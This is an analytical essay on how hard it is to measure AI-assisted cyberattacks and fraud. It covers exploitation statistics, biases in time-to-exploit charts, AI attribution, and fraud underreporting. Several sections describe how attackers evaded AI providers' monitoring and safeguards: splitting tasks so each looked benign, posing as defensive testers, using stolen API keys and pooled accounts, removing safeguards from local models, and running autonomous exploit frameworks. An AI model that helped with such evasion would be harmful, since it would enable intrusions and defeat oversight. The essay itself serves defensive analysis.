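For more than five years, an exploit with this potential did not appear in the public record of attacks. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry, so the attack was recorded as exploiting an n-day, a known flaw on computers that had not been updated. In a table of incidents sorted by type of flaw, the damage would appear to come from slow patching alone. Disclosure at the start would have given users years to install the patch, though slow patching did contribute, and some computers would have remained vulnerable however early Microsoft had learned of the flaw.

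Symantec reported in 2019 that an espionage group linked to China had been using variants of other agency tools since at least March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked those tools. It suggested that the group might have reconstructed them after observing an attack. This use went publicly unreported for three years, even though the tools had become famous in the meantime.

The US government decides whether to disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under rules the White House published in November 2017, an agency that discovers a previously unknown flaw submits it to a board of intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence, police work and military operations against how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much harm they could do with it. Members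 try to reach a consensus and vote if they cannot. Agreements with foreign governments or private companies can restrict what the government may disclose, so it may be unable to disclose a flaw when it has bought the exploit.

Published figures give only part of the outcome. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws it had reviewed internally in products made or used in the United States. The percentage does not show how long the agency used those flaws before disclosing them, or how serious the rest were. The first official count made public under the present process covers 2023. The journalist Kim Zetter reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws that year, including 10 that had gone through the process in earlier years.

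The public report did not give the number of flaws the government kept secret. If the NSA's old percentage applied to the whole government, 39 disclosures would imply about four flaws kept. If the government disclosed only half of what it reviewed, it kept 39. The ten older flaws at least show that the board can reverse a decision or complete a delayed disclosure.

### What rose in 2026

Reported exploitation increased sharply in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers both zero-days and n-days. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the study, gives its count of flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August as 141, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott,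 2026) cites a Google figure of almost 100% growth, which depends on the baseline period.

The eight-month count is incomplete, so it understates the rise. Attackers had at most eight months to exploit a flaw disclosed in 2026, and only days if it was disclosed in late August, compared with up to a year for the 2025 figure.

Some of the rise in recorded exploitation may also reflect better detection. Monthly disclosures of new flaws, exploited or not, went from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and Google attributes part of that increase to AI. When researchers find and publish a flaw that somebody was already exploiting in secret, an old attack that would previously have stayed hidden can enter the record as a new one.

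Google's researchers say the increase comes from the rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They suggest that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a patched program with the unpatched version than to search for an unknown flaw. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven days.

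This is good evidence about the attacks that Google saw. It is weaker evidence about all attacks, because defenders know what to look for once a flaw is public. Suppose that attackers exploit 100 n-days and 100 zero-days, and that defenders notice 60% of the n-days and 10% of the zero-days. The record contains 60 n-days and 10 zero-days. If attackers triple their use of zero-days and nothing else changes, it contains 60 and 30. N-days still make up two thirds of the recorded cases, even though attackers now exploit three times as many zero-days as n-days. The record also omits exploits that attackers have found but not yet used.

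Google's reading carries weight against the possibility that AI has given large numbers of careless criminals their own zero-days, because many would have used them in conspicuous attacks and investigators would probably have noticed. But a state service that had used AI to triple its private stock of zero-days would leave no comparable trace.

Later figures complicate the September reading. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports 22 zero-days in August 2026, against a monthly average of eight in 2025. If zero-days surfaced independently at a steady eight a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 30,000 months. Clustering makes such a month more likely than that, since a single phone exploit can add three zero-days at once, and one unusual month does not establish a trend. The jump is still hard to dismiss as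 chance. More attacks, better detection or less careful attackers could explain it, and Otto's article describes automated attack tools that sacrifice stealth for speed.

Other counts of the same period use different rules. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, lists 70 flaws that were actively exploited or "operationally weaponized" in August. That is half of Google's total for eight months, but Recorded Future's list can include flaws without a confirmed attack, so the two totals can't be combined into one trend.

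### Why time-to-exploit charts exaggerate the speed-up

Charts of "time-to-exploit" show the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw after its disclosure, for all the exploited flaws from each year. Flaws from recent years have had little time to be exploited late, so a falling average is weaker evidence than it appears that attackers are moving faster.

Suppose attackers' behaviour never changes. Of every 100 flaws they eventually exploit, they exploit 50 one month after disclosure and the other 50 after three years. An analyst would see all 100 exploited in a group disclosed more than three years ago, but only the first 50 in a group disclosed six months ago.

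| | Old group, all exploitation recorded | Group disclosed six months ago |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws on record | 100 | 50 |
| Average time to exploitation | 18.5 months | 1 month |
| Share exploited within a month | 50% | 100% |

On a chart, the average would fall from 18.5 months to one because of truncation, since a flaw enters the data only if somebody has already exploited it. The average for the recent flaws would be correct once they were more than three years old, but by then newer groups would show the same false drop.

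The most prominent of these charts is the Zero Day Clock, a public website endorsed by several well-known security experts. According to Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days for flaws with 2018 identifiers to 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for 2025. The page lists five rules for cleaning the data, such as discarding impossible dates, but none gives flaws from every year the same follow-up time. The figures come from an audit on 11 May 2026, when attackers had had more than seven years to exploit a flaw published in 2018 but at most about 130 days to exploit one published in 2026. No flaw published in 2025 can show a delay of 771 days, the 2018 median, until February 2027.

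Zero Day Clock uses a curve that assumes exponential decay to predict even shorter times in future. The audit confirmed that an independent AI agent could reproduce the published numbers and that the curve fitted them closely, but neither check can reveal a bias already in the data.

The Zero Day Clock's chart of how long flaws remain unexploited includes only flaws that attackers have exploited. A group's line therefore has to reach zero by the age of the oldest flaw in the group, however many other flaws attackers will exploit later. Readers have mistaken this effect for faster exploitation. Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* reports that no current flaws remained unexploited beyond six weeks, compared with about 24% of the previous year's.

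By August 2026 the Clock's average for the current year was minus 23 hours, meaning that exploitation came before disclosure on average. But a partial year can make the average negative even when the true average is positive, because later exploitation has not yet been recorded. Suppose attackers exploit half of a year's flaws ten days before disclosure and half 1,000 days after it. The true average is plus 495 days, but the recorded average is minus ten days until the later exploitation occurs. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, acknowledges that a partial year biases the average downwards, but wrongly argues that the bias cannot make it negative. Gerlach is right that some exploitation must have come before disclosure, but that was also true in 2018.

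### Other faults in the dates

The early years have the opposite problem. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its catalogue of exploited flaws, one of the Clock's main sources, in November 2021. If attackers exploited a flaw in 2018 but CISA listed it only in 2022, the listing date makes the delay look like several years. The Clock checks a second database for earlier dates for flaws from before 2022, but this reduces the error only when that database has an earlier date.

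Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, also criticises the Clock's disclosure dates. The Clock uses the date a flaw was entered in the official US database, but researchers may have published the flaw elsewhere much earlier. An attack that followed publication can therefore look like a zero-day attack. Jericho, who works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with the Clock's sources, found that the Clock listed 320 zero-days for 2024, while VulnDB had 89. Google counted 78 for that year. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the Clock includes flaws exploited on the day of disclosure and Google requires exploitation before a patch was publicly available.

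One of the Clock's cleaning rules discards any case in which exploitation came more than 180 days before disclosure, on the grounds that real zero-day campaigns usually start 30 to 90 days before. In Bilge and Dumitras's 2012 study, the average was 312 days. The Clock treats the discarded records as errors, and many may well be, but the rule would also discard a real attack that stayed hidden for a year.

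### What remains of the acceleration

Truncation removes slow cases from recent years, which raises the share of fast cases but not their number. The number is therefore more informative. Multiplying the Clock's yearly totals by its percentages gives the approximate number of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of disclosure: 52 from 2018, 153 from 2022, 298 from 2024 and 261 from 2025.

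These cases made up 19% of exploited flaws for 2018 and 54% for 2025. If the true share for 2025 were still 19%, attackers would have to begin exploiting about 890 more flaws from that year, beyond the 483 already recorded. That is implausible, so truncation is unlikely to explain the whole change. Better record-keeping explains some of it, especially before 2022. But the number of fast cases almost doubled between 2022 and 2024, when CISA's catalogue already existed. Investigators may have continued to improve during that time, and the total number of published flaws also grew.

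*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a critique of the EU's product security law, repeated the analysis with the EU's vulnerability database. The median delay before a flaw entered the catalogue of exploited flaws fell from 202 days for flaws from 2021 to 24 for 2022 and 5 for 2023. The first drop is unreliable because most flaws from 2021 were published before CISA's catalogue existed. The second is better evidence, but it comes from nearly the same data as the Clock's. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that 99.8% of the EU records also appear in CISA's catalogue, so the analysis tests a different way of dating the same cases.

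Some real acceleration therefore seems likely, but these charts do not show that AI caused it. Mayoral-Vilches notes that most of the decline came between 2018 and 2023, before AI agents capable of such work were in use. Google's 2026 count, which rose despite a shorter follow-up, and cases such as BeyondTrust are stronger evidence that AI had an effect.

A fairer chart would track every published flaw for the same period, say 90 days, and show what share attackers exploited in that time. Its line would be flat in the example where behaviour doesn't change. The chart would still omit flaws that attackers exploited without anyone noticing, and flaws that never became public. VulnDB alone lists more than 800 exploited flaws that have no identifier in the public system the Clock depends on.

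### Discoveries withheld for protection

In the "Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography" of 5 December 2026, the companies said they had found weaknesses in the methods that keep digital information secure. They had told the US government about them, and they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep people from using their models to develop new attacks.

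No count of exploited flaws includes these findings, and none should, because there is no report that anyone has used them to cause harm. But they show that a few organisations can know about important weaknesses that appear in no public record. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a flaw is being withheld for protection or hoarded, because they can check whether a repair follows but not what the holders intend. A software company can often issue a patch within the customary 90 days, but replacing a widely used cryptographic method can take years.

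Outsiders also cannot yet test the companies' assurance about the immediate risk, because they would need details that the companies are right to protect. Telling the government does not remove the risk either. The NSA helps secure American communications, but it also breaks into those of other countries, and it kept the exploit EternalBlue secret for years.

The New York Times reported in early December that the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptographic research. Their statement announced no pause. In "In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less", the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

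## How do investigators learn that AI was used, and whom do they miss?

Google's count of exploited zero-days does not separate those that attackers found or built with AI from the rest. Investigators usually reconstruct an attack from the malware and log entries it left behind, which can look the same whether a person or a model wrote the commands. Recognising AI's part in an attack (AI attribution) is therefore a separate task from discovering the attack. Suppose investigators discover a tenth of all AI-assisted operations and recognise AI's part in a fifth of those. They would then record 2% of all AI-assisted operations as AI-assisted and another 8% as ordinary attacks.

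One organisation may know how an attack works while another knows that AI was used in it. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of hijacking hotel WiFi to steal data and deliver malware to guests. Two months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that a Russian espionage group using this method had relied on the company's AI model, Claude, at every stage, from drawing up target lists to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic knew this because the group had sent its requests to Anthropic's own service.

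### Logs of a provider's own models

A company that runs an AI model for its customers can examine their requests, which are the most direct evidence of AI use available. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) relies on this evidence. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic inferred this from the pace of the requests, which reached several operations per second, too fast for a person to direct each step.

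Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but does not set out its evidence. Its claim that the campaign used AI is much easier to accept, since the company was running the model.

Anthropic could detect this capable actor because it used a monitored service. The operators avoided detection at first by splitting their attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and by claiming to work for security firms carrying out defensive tests, but their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Anthropic also could not see the whole operation, because the group apparently passed its access to other teams, who may have continued spying without Claude.

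A provider's logs, unlike records of attacks, can show an exploit before anyone uses it. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose automated system searched network appliances for flaws and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The group added working exploits to a private collection, so the logs gave a rare view of hoarding as it happened. Two members were undergraduates. Anthropic warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, which makes it harder to sort even the recorded cases by type of actor.

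Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude, so its main blind spot is the use of models it does not run. Stolen credentials can also hide misuse. Customers' software connects to a model with an API key, a secret code that works like a password, and anyone who steals the key can send requests in the customer's name. Anthropic found a French-speaking activist who had run a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners. Another group used a victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic eventually found both cases, but the delay suggests that it may have missed shorter or less conspicuous ones.

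### Traces in recovered code

Investigators who can't see an attacker's prompts can still study the attacker's programs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI. The exploit let anyone with a valid password bypass the second login check in a popular administration tool, and criminals planned to use it in a mass attack. Google reported the flaw to the vendor and may have prevented the attack, although SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) says the criminals' own errors probably also interfered with it.

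Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped to find the flaw and turn it into a working exploit. The script was in textbook style, with detailed help menus and many tutorial-style explanations. It also gave an invented score on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. An unreported flaw has no published score, and a criminal has little reason to make one up, but a language model might well add one because descriptions of flaws usually include it.

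This is good evidence that a model wrote at least part of the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for the code. Google also points to the type of flaw, a logic error in which the developer built in an unjustified assumption of trust. Language models are better than conventional scanning tools at spotting such errors, but skilled people find them too. Google does not believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini, and did not name another. If they used another company's model, that company may have had the prompts in its logs.

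Most of the clues in the script would have disappeared if someone had tidied it before use. The invented score was also a mistake, and models that make fewer mistakes will leave fewer such clues. State-linked groups can leave clues too. Google Threat Intelligence Group found Russia-linked malware with comments that identified blocks of code as unused. The attackers had apparently asked a model to write these blocks as padding to disguise what the program did.

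Traces of AI in a script do not always mean that the attacker used AI. On 21 October 2026, vendors patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Someone who downloads and runs such a script leaves the same traces as the person who had a model write it. Copying is less likely to explain the traces in the May zero-day exploit, because the flaw was not yet public.

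Some malware contacts a model while it is running, which leaves much less doubt that AI was used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a program that a Russian state-backed group used against Ukraine. The program contained instructions to a language model, which returned commands for collecting documents and information about the victim's computer. But an attacker who uses AI only to prepare the malware has no need to include such instructions.

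An intruder's behavior inside a network may also reveal that AI was used. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which autonomous agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. Speed is a more ambiguous clue. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that researchers used language models to produce working exploits for two flaws in print-management software within a day of disclosure. Attackers who began a campaign four days after disclosure are thought to have used language models too, but skilled people might also have written the exploits in that time.

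### Servers that attackers left open

Google had unusually complete evidence about the attack framework it calls "exploit_agent" because the operators had left a server exposed to the internet. Riley reports that the server held the framework and data stolen from victims. The framework continually compared popular web software before and after each patch to work out which flaw the vendor had fixed. It then drafted an exploit and ran it automatically. In November 2026, Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole process without human direction.

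Investigators had the framework, so they had little doubt that AI was used, but they knew less about the people behind it. Google named no group or state, and Otto explains that the description "Russian-speaking" rests on comments in the code, which somebody else could have planted.

Only two months earlier, Google had said it had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. Someone may have started running them in the meantime, or someone already running them may have revealed the attacks through carelessness with a server. The date of a first sighting is therefore a poor guide to when a practice began, though it sets a latest possible date.

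Google says that such frameworks are easier to detect "for now" because agents acting without restrictions leave a noisy trail. The noise may come more from how the agents are used than from the technology. The exploit_agent framework targeted flaws that vendors had just patched, so it had to work fast, before users installed the patches. But the owner of a valuable zero-day would have good reason to make an AI agent work slowly and try fewer targets. Noisy attacks are therefore likely to make up a larger share of the AI-run attacks that investigators find than of all AI-run attacks.

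### Confessions, leaks and advertisements

A confession or a leaked archive of messages could reveal AI use that left no technical trace, but investigators cannot plan for either, since both usually depend on an arrest, a quarrel or a theft. Advertisements are a steadier source. Google Threat Intelligence Group monitors English- and Russian-language criminal forums, and found in 2025 that almost every notable AI tool on sale there was advertised as helping with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or other information.

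Such advertisements show what sellers think criminals want, but not how many people use the tools or whether they work. The advertisements can also be false. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. And a state service that builds tools for its own use has no reason to advertise them.

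### The same operations, run more carefully

The three main cases came to light in different ways, so the operators would have needed different precautions to avoid discovery. The table gives a plausible outcome for each case if the operators had controlled their traces better, and if they had run a downloaded model on their own machines.

| Case | What revealed the AI | With tidier operators | With a private model |
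|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 zero-day | Features of the script | Google finds the exploit but probably not the AI | Little change, because the script looks the same |
| exploit_agent | The framework on an open server | Victims see rapid automated attacks and may suspect AI | Little change while the server is open |
| 2025 espionage campaign | Requests to Claude | Anthropic notices later, or not at all | Anthropic sees nothing |

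Running a model privately matters most in the espionage case. The operators relied overwhelmingly on common, freely available security tools, so a victim who found the intrusion would have had little custom malware to examine. The speed of the attack might have raised suspicion, but conventional software can also scan a network faster than a person can. Investigators might have recorded one or two competent intrusions at separate organisations without connecting them to each other or to AI.

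Google's analysts believe that much AI use goes unrecognised. John Hultquist, chief analyst of the company's threat intelligence group, told SiliconANGLE that for every zero-day traced to AI there are "probably many more". That is a reasonable guess, since investigators recognise AI use partly from comments that anyone could delete, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many are missed. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a broader claim, made by Google researchers in September 2026, that every attacker now uses AI "in some capacity".

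The broader claim may well be true, but it makes AI attribution less informative. If translating an email with a chatbot counts, the label applies to nearly every operation and does little to distinguish the dangerous ones. Mengesha and colleagues faced a similar problem when they had to assume that practically every sophisticated attack on a bank used AI. An analyst would then need to know how much AI helped, which is harder to learn than whether the attacker used it. Investigators may be able to tell from a recovered script that a model wrote it, but not whether the attacker would have managed without the model.

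### Have attackers moved to private models?

Providers have published accounts of misuse for several years, but some observers expected this source of evidence to disappear. In June 2025, security expert Bruce Schneier commented on ten cases that OpenAI had just released. He predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that attackers would run their models locally within a year, "and we won't have this kind of visibility" (Schneier, 2025).

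Taken literally, the prediction was wrong. Anthropic says that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted operations by suspected state groups, spyware vendors and criminals who were still using Claude. In May 2026, Google was also still finding groups linked to China and North Korea using Gemini.

Attackers have nevertheless begun using local models. The exploit_agent framework combined leading commercial models with locally hosted ones. In November 2026, *BOSSAI*, an investigation by the security company Acronis, described a lone operator in Taiwan who ran twelve AI agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including thefts of medical data.

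The operator of BOSSAI used commercial models to build the infrastructure, but those models repeatedly refused to look for flaws or attack anyone. Chinese open models refused too. The operator then turned to local models with their safeguards removed. These were less effective and often made mistakes, and the operator had limited computing power to run them. The agents also skipped potentially valuable targets, including a military base in Honduras, because they had classified these as out of scope.

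Acronis provides evidence for Schneier's mechanism, since refusals by monitored models pushed an attacker towards private ones. It also shows why the move to private models has been slower than Schneier expected. But we can infer little from an individual's difficulties about a state service, which could afford more computers and employ people to correct the agents' mistakes.

Attackers who use a model that anyone can download do not always run it on their own machines. The Russian program used against Ukraine sent its requests to such a model through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other people. Google Threat Intelligence Group believes the program used stolen access codes. A hosting company could in principle have noticed the requests, but not if the attackers had run the model on their own machines.

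Published reports can test only part of the prediction. Providers can report only on people who use their services, so they would keep finding some state-linked users even if most others had left. Investigators discover users of private models mainly by finding their infrastructure. The 2026 reports therefore disprove the claim that providers would lose sight of everyone, but they cannot show whether some of the most capable actors have left. A claim that they have left needs evidence from other sources.

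### What keeps capable actors on monitored services

Attackers have a strong reason to keep using commercial models if those models work better than the free ones they can run themselves, and their behaviour suggests that many think they do. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, with the stated aim of reaching an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen approaches failed. Google Threat Intelligence Group found groups linked to China using tools that automatically register premium accounts or pool many accounts.

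A group that insists on the best model must send its requests to a company that may read them, which makes secrecy harder. Each new generation of commercial models can again tempt groups to take that risk. Having the best model matters less for simple tasks, which a weaker private model may do well enough. A careful group could also keep its sensitive work on a private model and use a commercial one only for requests that look harmless.

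The same examples show attackers trying to use monitored services without being recognised. Pooled accounts spread one group's requests among many apparent customers, and a stolen key hides them among a real customer's requests. A provider may therefore fail to detect attackers even when they use its servers. Stricter safeguards may also push attackers to services the provider cannot see. The only misuse Anthropic found of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, was one case of illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another. Its safeguards may have kept attackers out, as the company believes, but some of those attackers may have gone to other services instead.

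Providers can help others detect misuse by sharing what they find. Anthropic notified the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations about the 2025 campaign, so people who could not see Claude's logs could look for the same intruders in their own networks. In another case, an Iranian state-backed group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and Google Threat Intelligence Group used this to disrupt the group's wider campaign. Even a group that does most of its work on private models may expose itself through one careless request like this. But someone has to detect a group before there is anything to share, and a group that never uses a monitored service will be detected only if it makes a mistake elsewhere.

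### Counting banned accounts

Providers often report how many abusive accounts they have closed. The total depends on how many people misuse the service, how many accounts each of them holds, and how hard the provider looks. Bans may rise because a company doubled its team of investigators, even if misuse stayed the same, or fall because it cut the team, even if misuse grew. A company may report no bans because its product is safe or because it has no investigators.

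In the largest public analysis of such accounts, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

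Better detection alone could produce a change of that size. Suppose 600 low-risk and 400 higher-risk accounts misuse a service in each half-year, and the provider always catches 40% of the low-risk ones. It catches 30% of the higher-risk accounts in the first half-year, then improves its methods and catches 75% in the second.

| | Low-risk accounts banned | Higher-risk accounts banned | Higher-risk share of bans |
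|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 240 | 120 | 33% |
| Second half | 240 | 300 | 56% |

Misuse does not change in this invented example. But detection would have to improve a lot to explain the rise, and Guru and colleagues have other reasons to think part of it is real. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also saw more requests for help with live intrusions, such as finding user accounts inside a network. Those requests came from the same banned accounts, so a change in what Anthropic detects could also affect how many of them are counted.

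Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of bans because Anthropic had enough detail to classify what the users were doing, so people who revealed little about their plans are more likely to be missing. An account also doesn't necessarily correspond to one person or group. An actor who replaces each closed account may add dozens to the total, and one who uses a stolen key may add none.

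A provider that looks mainly for heavy or varied use may overlook the most dangerous users. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used only 30 of the attack techniques in the classification, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each did. Guru and colleagues found that the group stood out because it had Claude link the stages of an attack. Anthropic has since changed its detection systems to look for this kind of use, so later counts may include more such cases even if the cases have not become more common.

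Only 54 of the 832 users (6.5%) asked Claude for help moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Attackers may seldom want AI's help at that stage. But a careful intruder also has the most to lose then by showing an outside company what is going on, and could use a private model instead.

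## How much AI-assisted fraud is never reported?

People who lose money to fraud have more reason to report it than a company whose email an intruder has secretly read, because they know what they lost and want it back. Most still never tell the authorities, and those who do can seldom say whether the fraudster used AI.

Official figures can miss an AI-assisted fraud in three ways. The victim may never notice it, as when a donor gives to an invented charity. The victim may notice but tell nobody, or tell only a bank. Or the victim may report the fraud without knowing that AI was involved, and the police then record it as an ordinary scam.

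Suppose that fraudsters use AI in 1,000 scams. Victims notice 800, report a tenth of those, and recognise AI in a tenth of the ones they report. Official data then contain 80 of the scams, and only eight are labelled as involving AI. An analyst who knows that victims report a tenth of the frauds they notice might multiply eight by ten and estimate 80 AI-assisted scams. That is still less than a tenth of the true number, because the estimate doesn't account for scams that victims never notice or for AI use that they don't recognise.

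### What the FBI's AI category counts

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises the complaints that the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received in 2025. Of 1,008,597 complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) were related to AI. These accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%. The FBI did not use this category in its figures for 2023 or 2024, so the data do not yet show a trend.

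The share of complaints that mention AI varies a great deal with the type of crime:

| Type of crime | All complaints | AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Employment | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% |
| Compromised business email | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

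Phishing ranks last, although almost every notable AI tool that Google found on criminal forums was advertised for it. The ranking probably reflects how easily victims can recognise AI as well as how often criminals use it. A phishing message is short, so a reader is unlikely to be able to tell that a model wrote it. Investment scams often feature a fake video of a celebrity or chief executive, which a victim can later recognise as AI-generated.

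Some complaints counted as AI-related may not involve fraudsters who used AI. The FBI heads its tables "AI references" and describes the investment losses as having "a reported AI-nexus", neither of which means that AI use was confirmed. Someone who lost money to a scheme selling a fake AI trading program might well mention AI in the complaint, even if the fraudsters never used a model. The published figures don't show how many complaints are like this.

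People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-related ones. Fraudsters may use AI less often against older people, or older victims may be less likely to recognise when it has been used.

### From a reporting rate to a loss

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has published an estimate of unreported losses and the calculation behind it. *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) starts with the about $12.7 billion that people of all ages reported losing in 2024. FTC staff then needed to know what share of losses victims report.

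In one set of surveys, 4.8% of fraud victims said they had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. Most of these frauds were small, with a median loss of $100 in the 2017 survey.

The other source was a study by the economist Devesh Raval, who used the records of nine companies that the FTC had pursued for fraud to check which customers had complained. On average, 2.0% had complained in cases where the typical customer lost less than $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where the typical loss was larger. The companies' records include customers who never realised they had been cheated, so these rates account for some unnoticed fraud. But they come from frauds that the FTC had already discovered, possibly because unusually many customers complained.

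The staff estimated the true loss by dividing the reported loss by the reporting rate. Victims reported $154 million in losses under $1,000 each, and dividing by 0.02 gives $7.7 billion. They reported $12.6 billion in larger losses, and dividing by 0.067 gives about $188 billion. The total, using unrounded figures, was $195.9 billion.

None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, although losses of that size made up 93% of the money victims reported losing. The FTC therefore made a second, lower estimate of $31.3 billion, which assumes that everyone who lost at least $10,000 reported it. In the table below, the top and bottom rows reproduce the FTC's two estimates, and the middle rows apply its method to two other reporting rates. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

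| Assumed reporting rate for losses of $10,000 or more | Losses under $1,000 | $1,000 to $10,000 | $10,000 or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.7 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 31.3 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 11.8 | 23.6 | 43.1 |
| 20% | 7.7 | 11.8 | 59.0 | 78.5 |
| 6.7% | 7.7 | 11.8 | 176.1 | 195.6 |

The difference of more than $160 billion comes entirely from one rate that nobody has measured. The total could exceed even the bottom row, reaching about $266 billion if the 4.8% from the surveys applied to losses of every size. That seems unlikely, since people who lose a great deal have more reason to complain, but someone who has lost a retirement fund to a fake romance may be too ashamed to tell anyone.

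The estimates for 2025 are just as uncertain. People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) gives the FTC's estimate of their true losses as $13.5 billion to $119.5 billion, while *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) puts the lower figure at $13.3 billion. The FTC acknowledges that "the scale of underreporting, particularly when losses are high, is not well understood".

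The upper estimate for older people was 47% higher than the year before. Because the method divides recorded losses by fixed rates, a rise in reporting increases the estimate just as a rise in fraud does. Raval and another economist, Michael Grosz, found that the number of reports rose substantially after the FTC made its complaints website easier to use, and most of all among older people.

Many reports omit the person's age. The FTC assumed that among people who lost similar amounts, those who left out their age were as likely to be old as those who gave it. This is the "missing at random" condition from medical records. The website study gives some reason to doubt it, since the redesign also led more people to state their age. The FTC thinks its assumption may lead it to understate older people's losses.

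### Adding AI to the estimate

Novak notes that the FTC's 2026 report has no data on scams that used AI. *The Scam Economy*, by the Consumer Federation of America, a consumer advocacy group, attempts an estimate based on complaints made to the FBI. The federation multiplies all reported losses for 2025 by 7.1 to account for under-reporting, which gives $148.2 billion. Its *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) states that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion".

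The estimate of $6.3 billion is 7.1 times the FBI's $893 million. It is included in the $148.2 billion, because the FBI uses "AI-related" as a label on complaints that it has already counted under another heading. The calculation also assumes that victims recognise AI whenever fraudsters use it. If AI had played a part in 30% of reported losses instead of 4.3%, the same multiplier would give about $44 billion. Failure to recognise AI could therefore matter as much as failure to report AI-assisted fraud.

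Other American totals are not an independent check on the FBI's figures. The FTC told Congress in March 2026 that consumers had reported losing over $7.9 billion to investment scams in 2025. That is close to the FBI's $8.6 billion, but the FTC's database includes some of the FBI's complaints.

### Asking people directly

Victim surveys can count fraud that victims were reluctant to report. Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales ask a random sample of people in private households about crimes they experienced in the past year, whether or not they told anyone. The Office for National Statistics used the answers to estimate that there were about 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, 31% more than a year earlier. Respondents in recent years have reported fewer than one fraud in seven to the police or to Action Fraud, then the national reporting centre.

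The English and Welsh figure implies at least seven frauds for each one reported, compared with about 21 on the FTC's survey figure. The two surveys define fraud differently, so the gap does not show that British victims are three times as likely to report it. The English and Welsh figure also counts incidents, many of which are small, and banks often refund the victims. Multiplying reported losses by seven would therefore repeat the mistake of applying a rate for small frauds to large ones.

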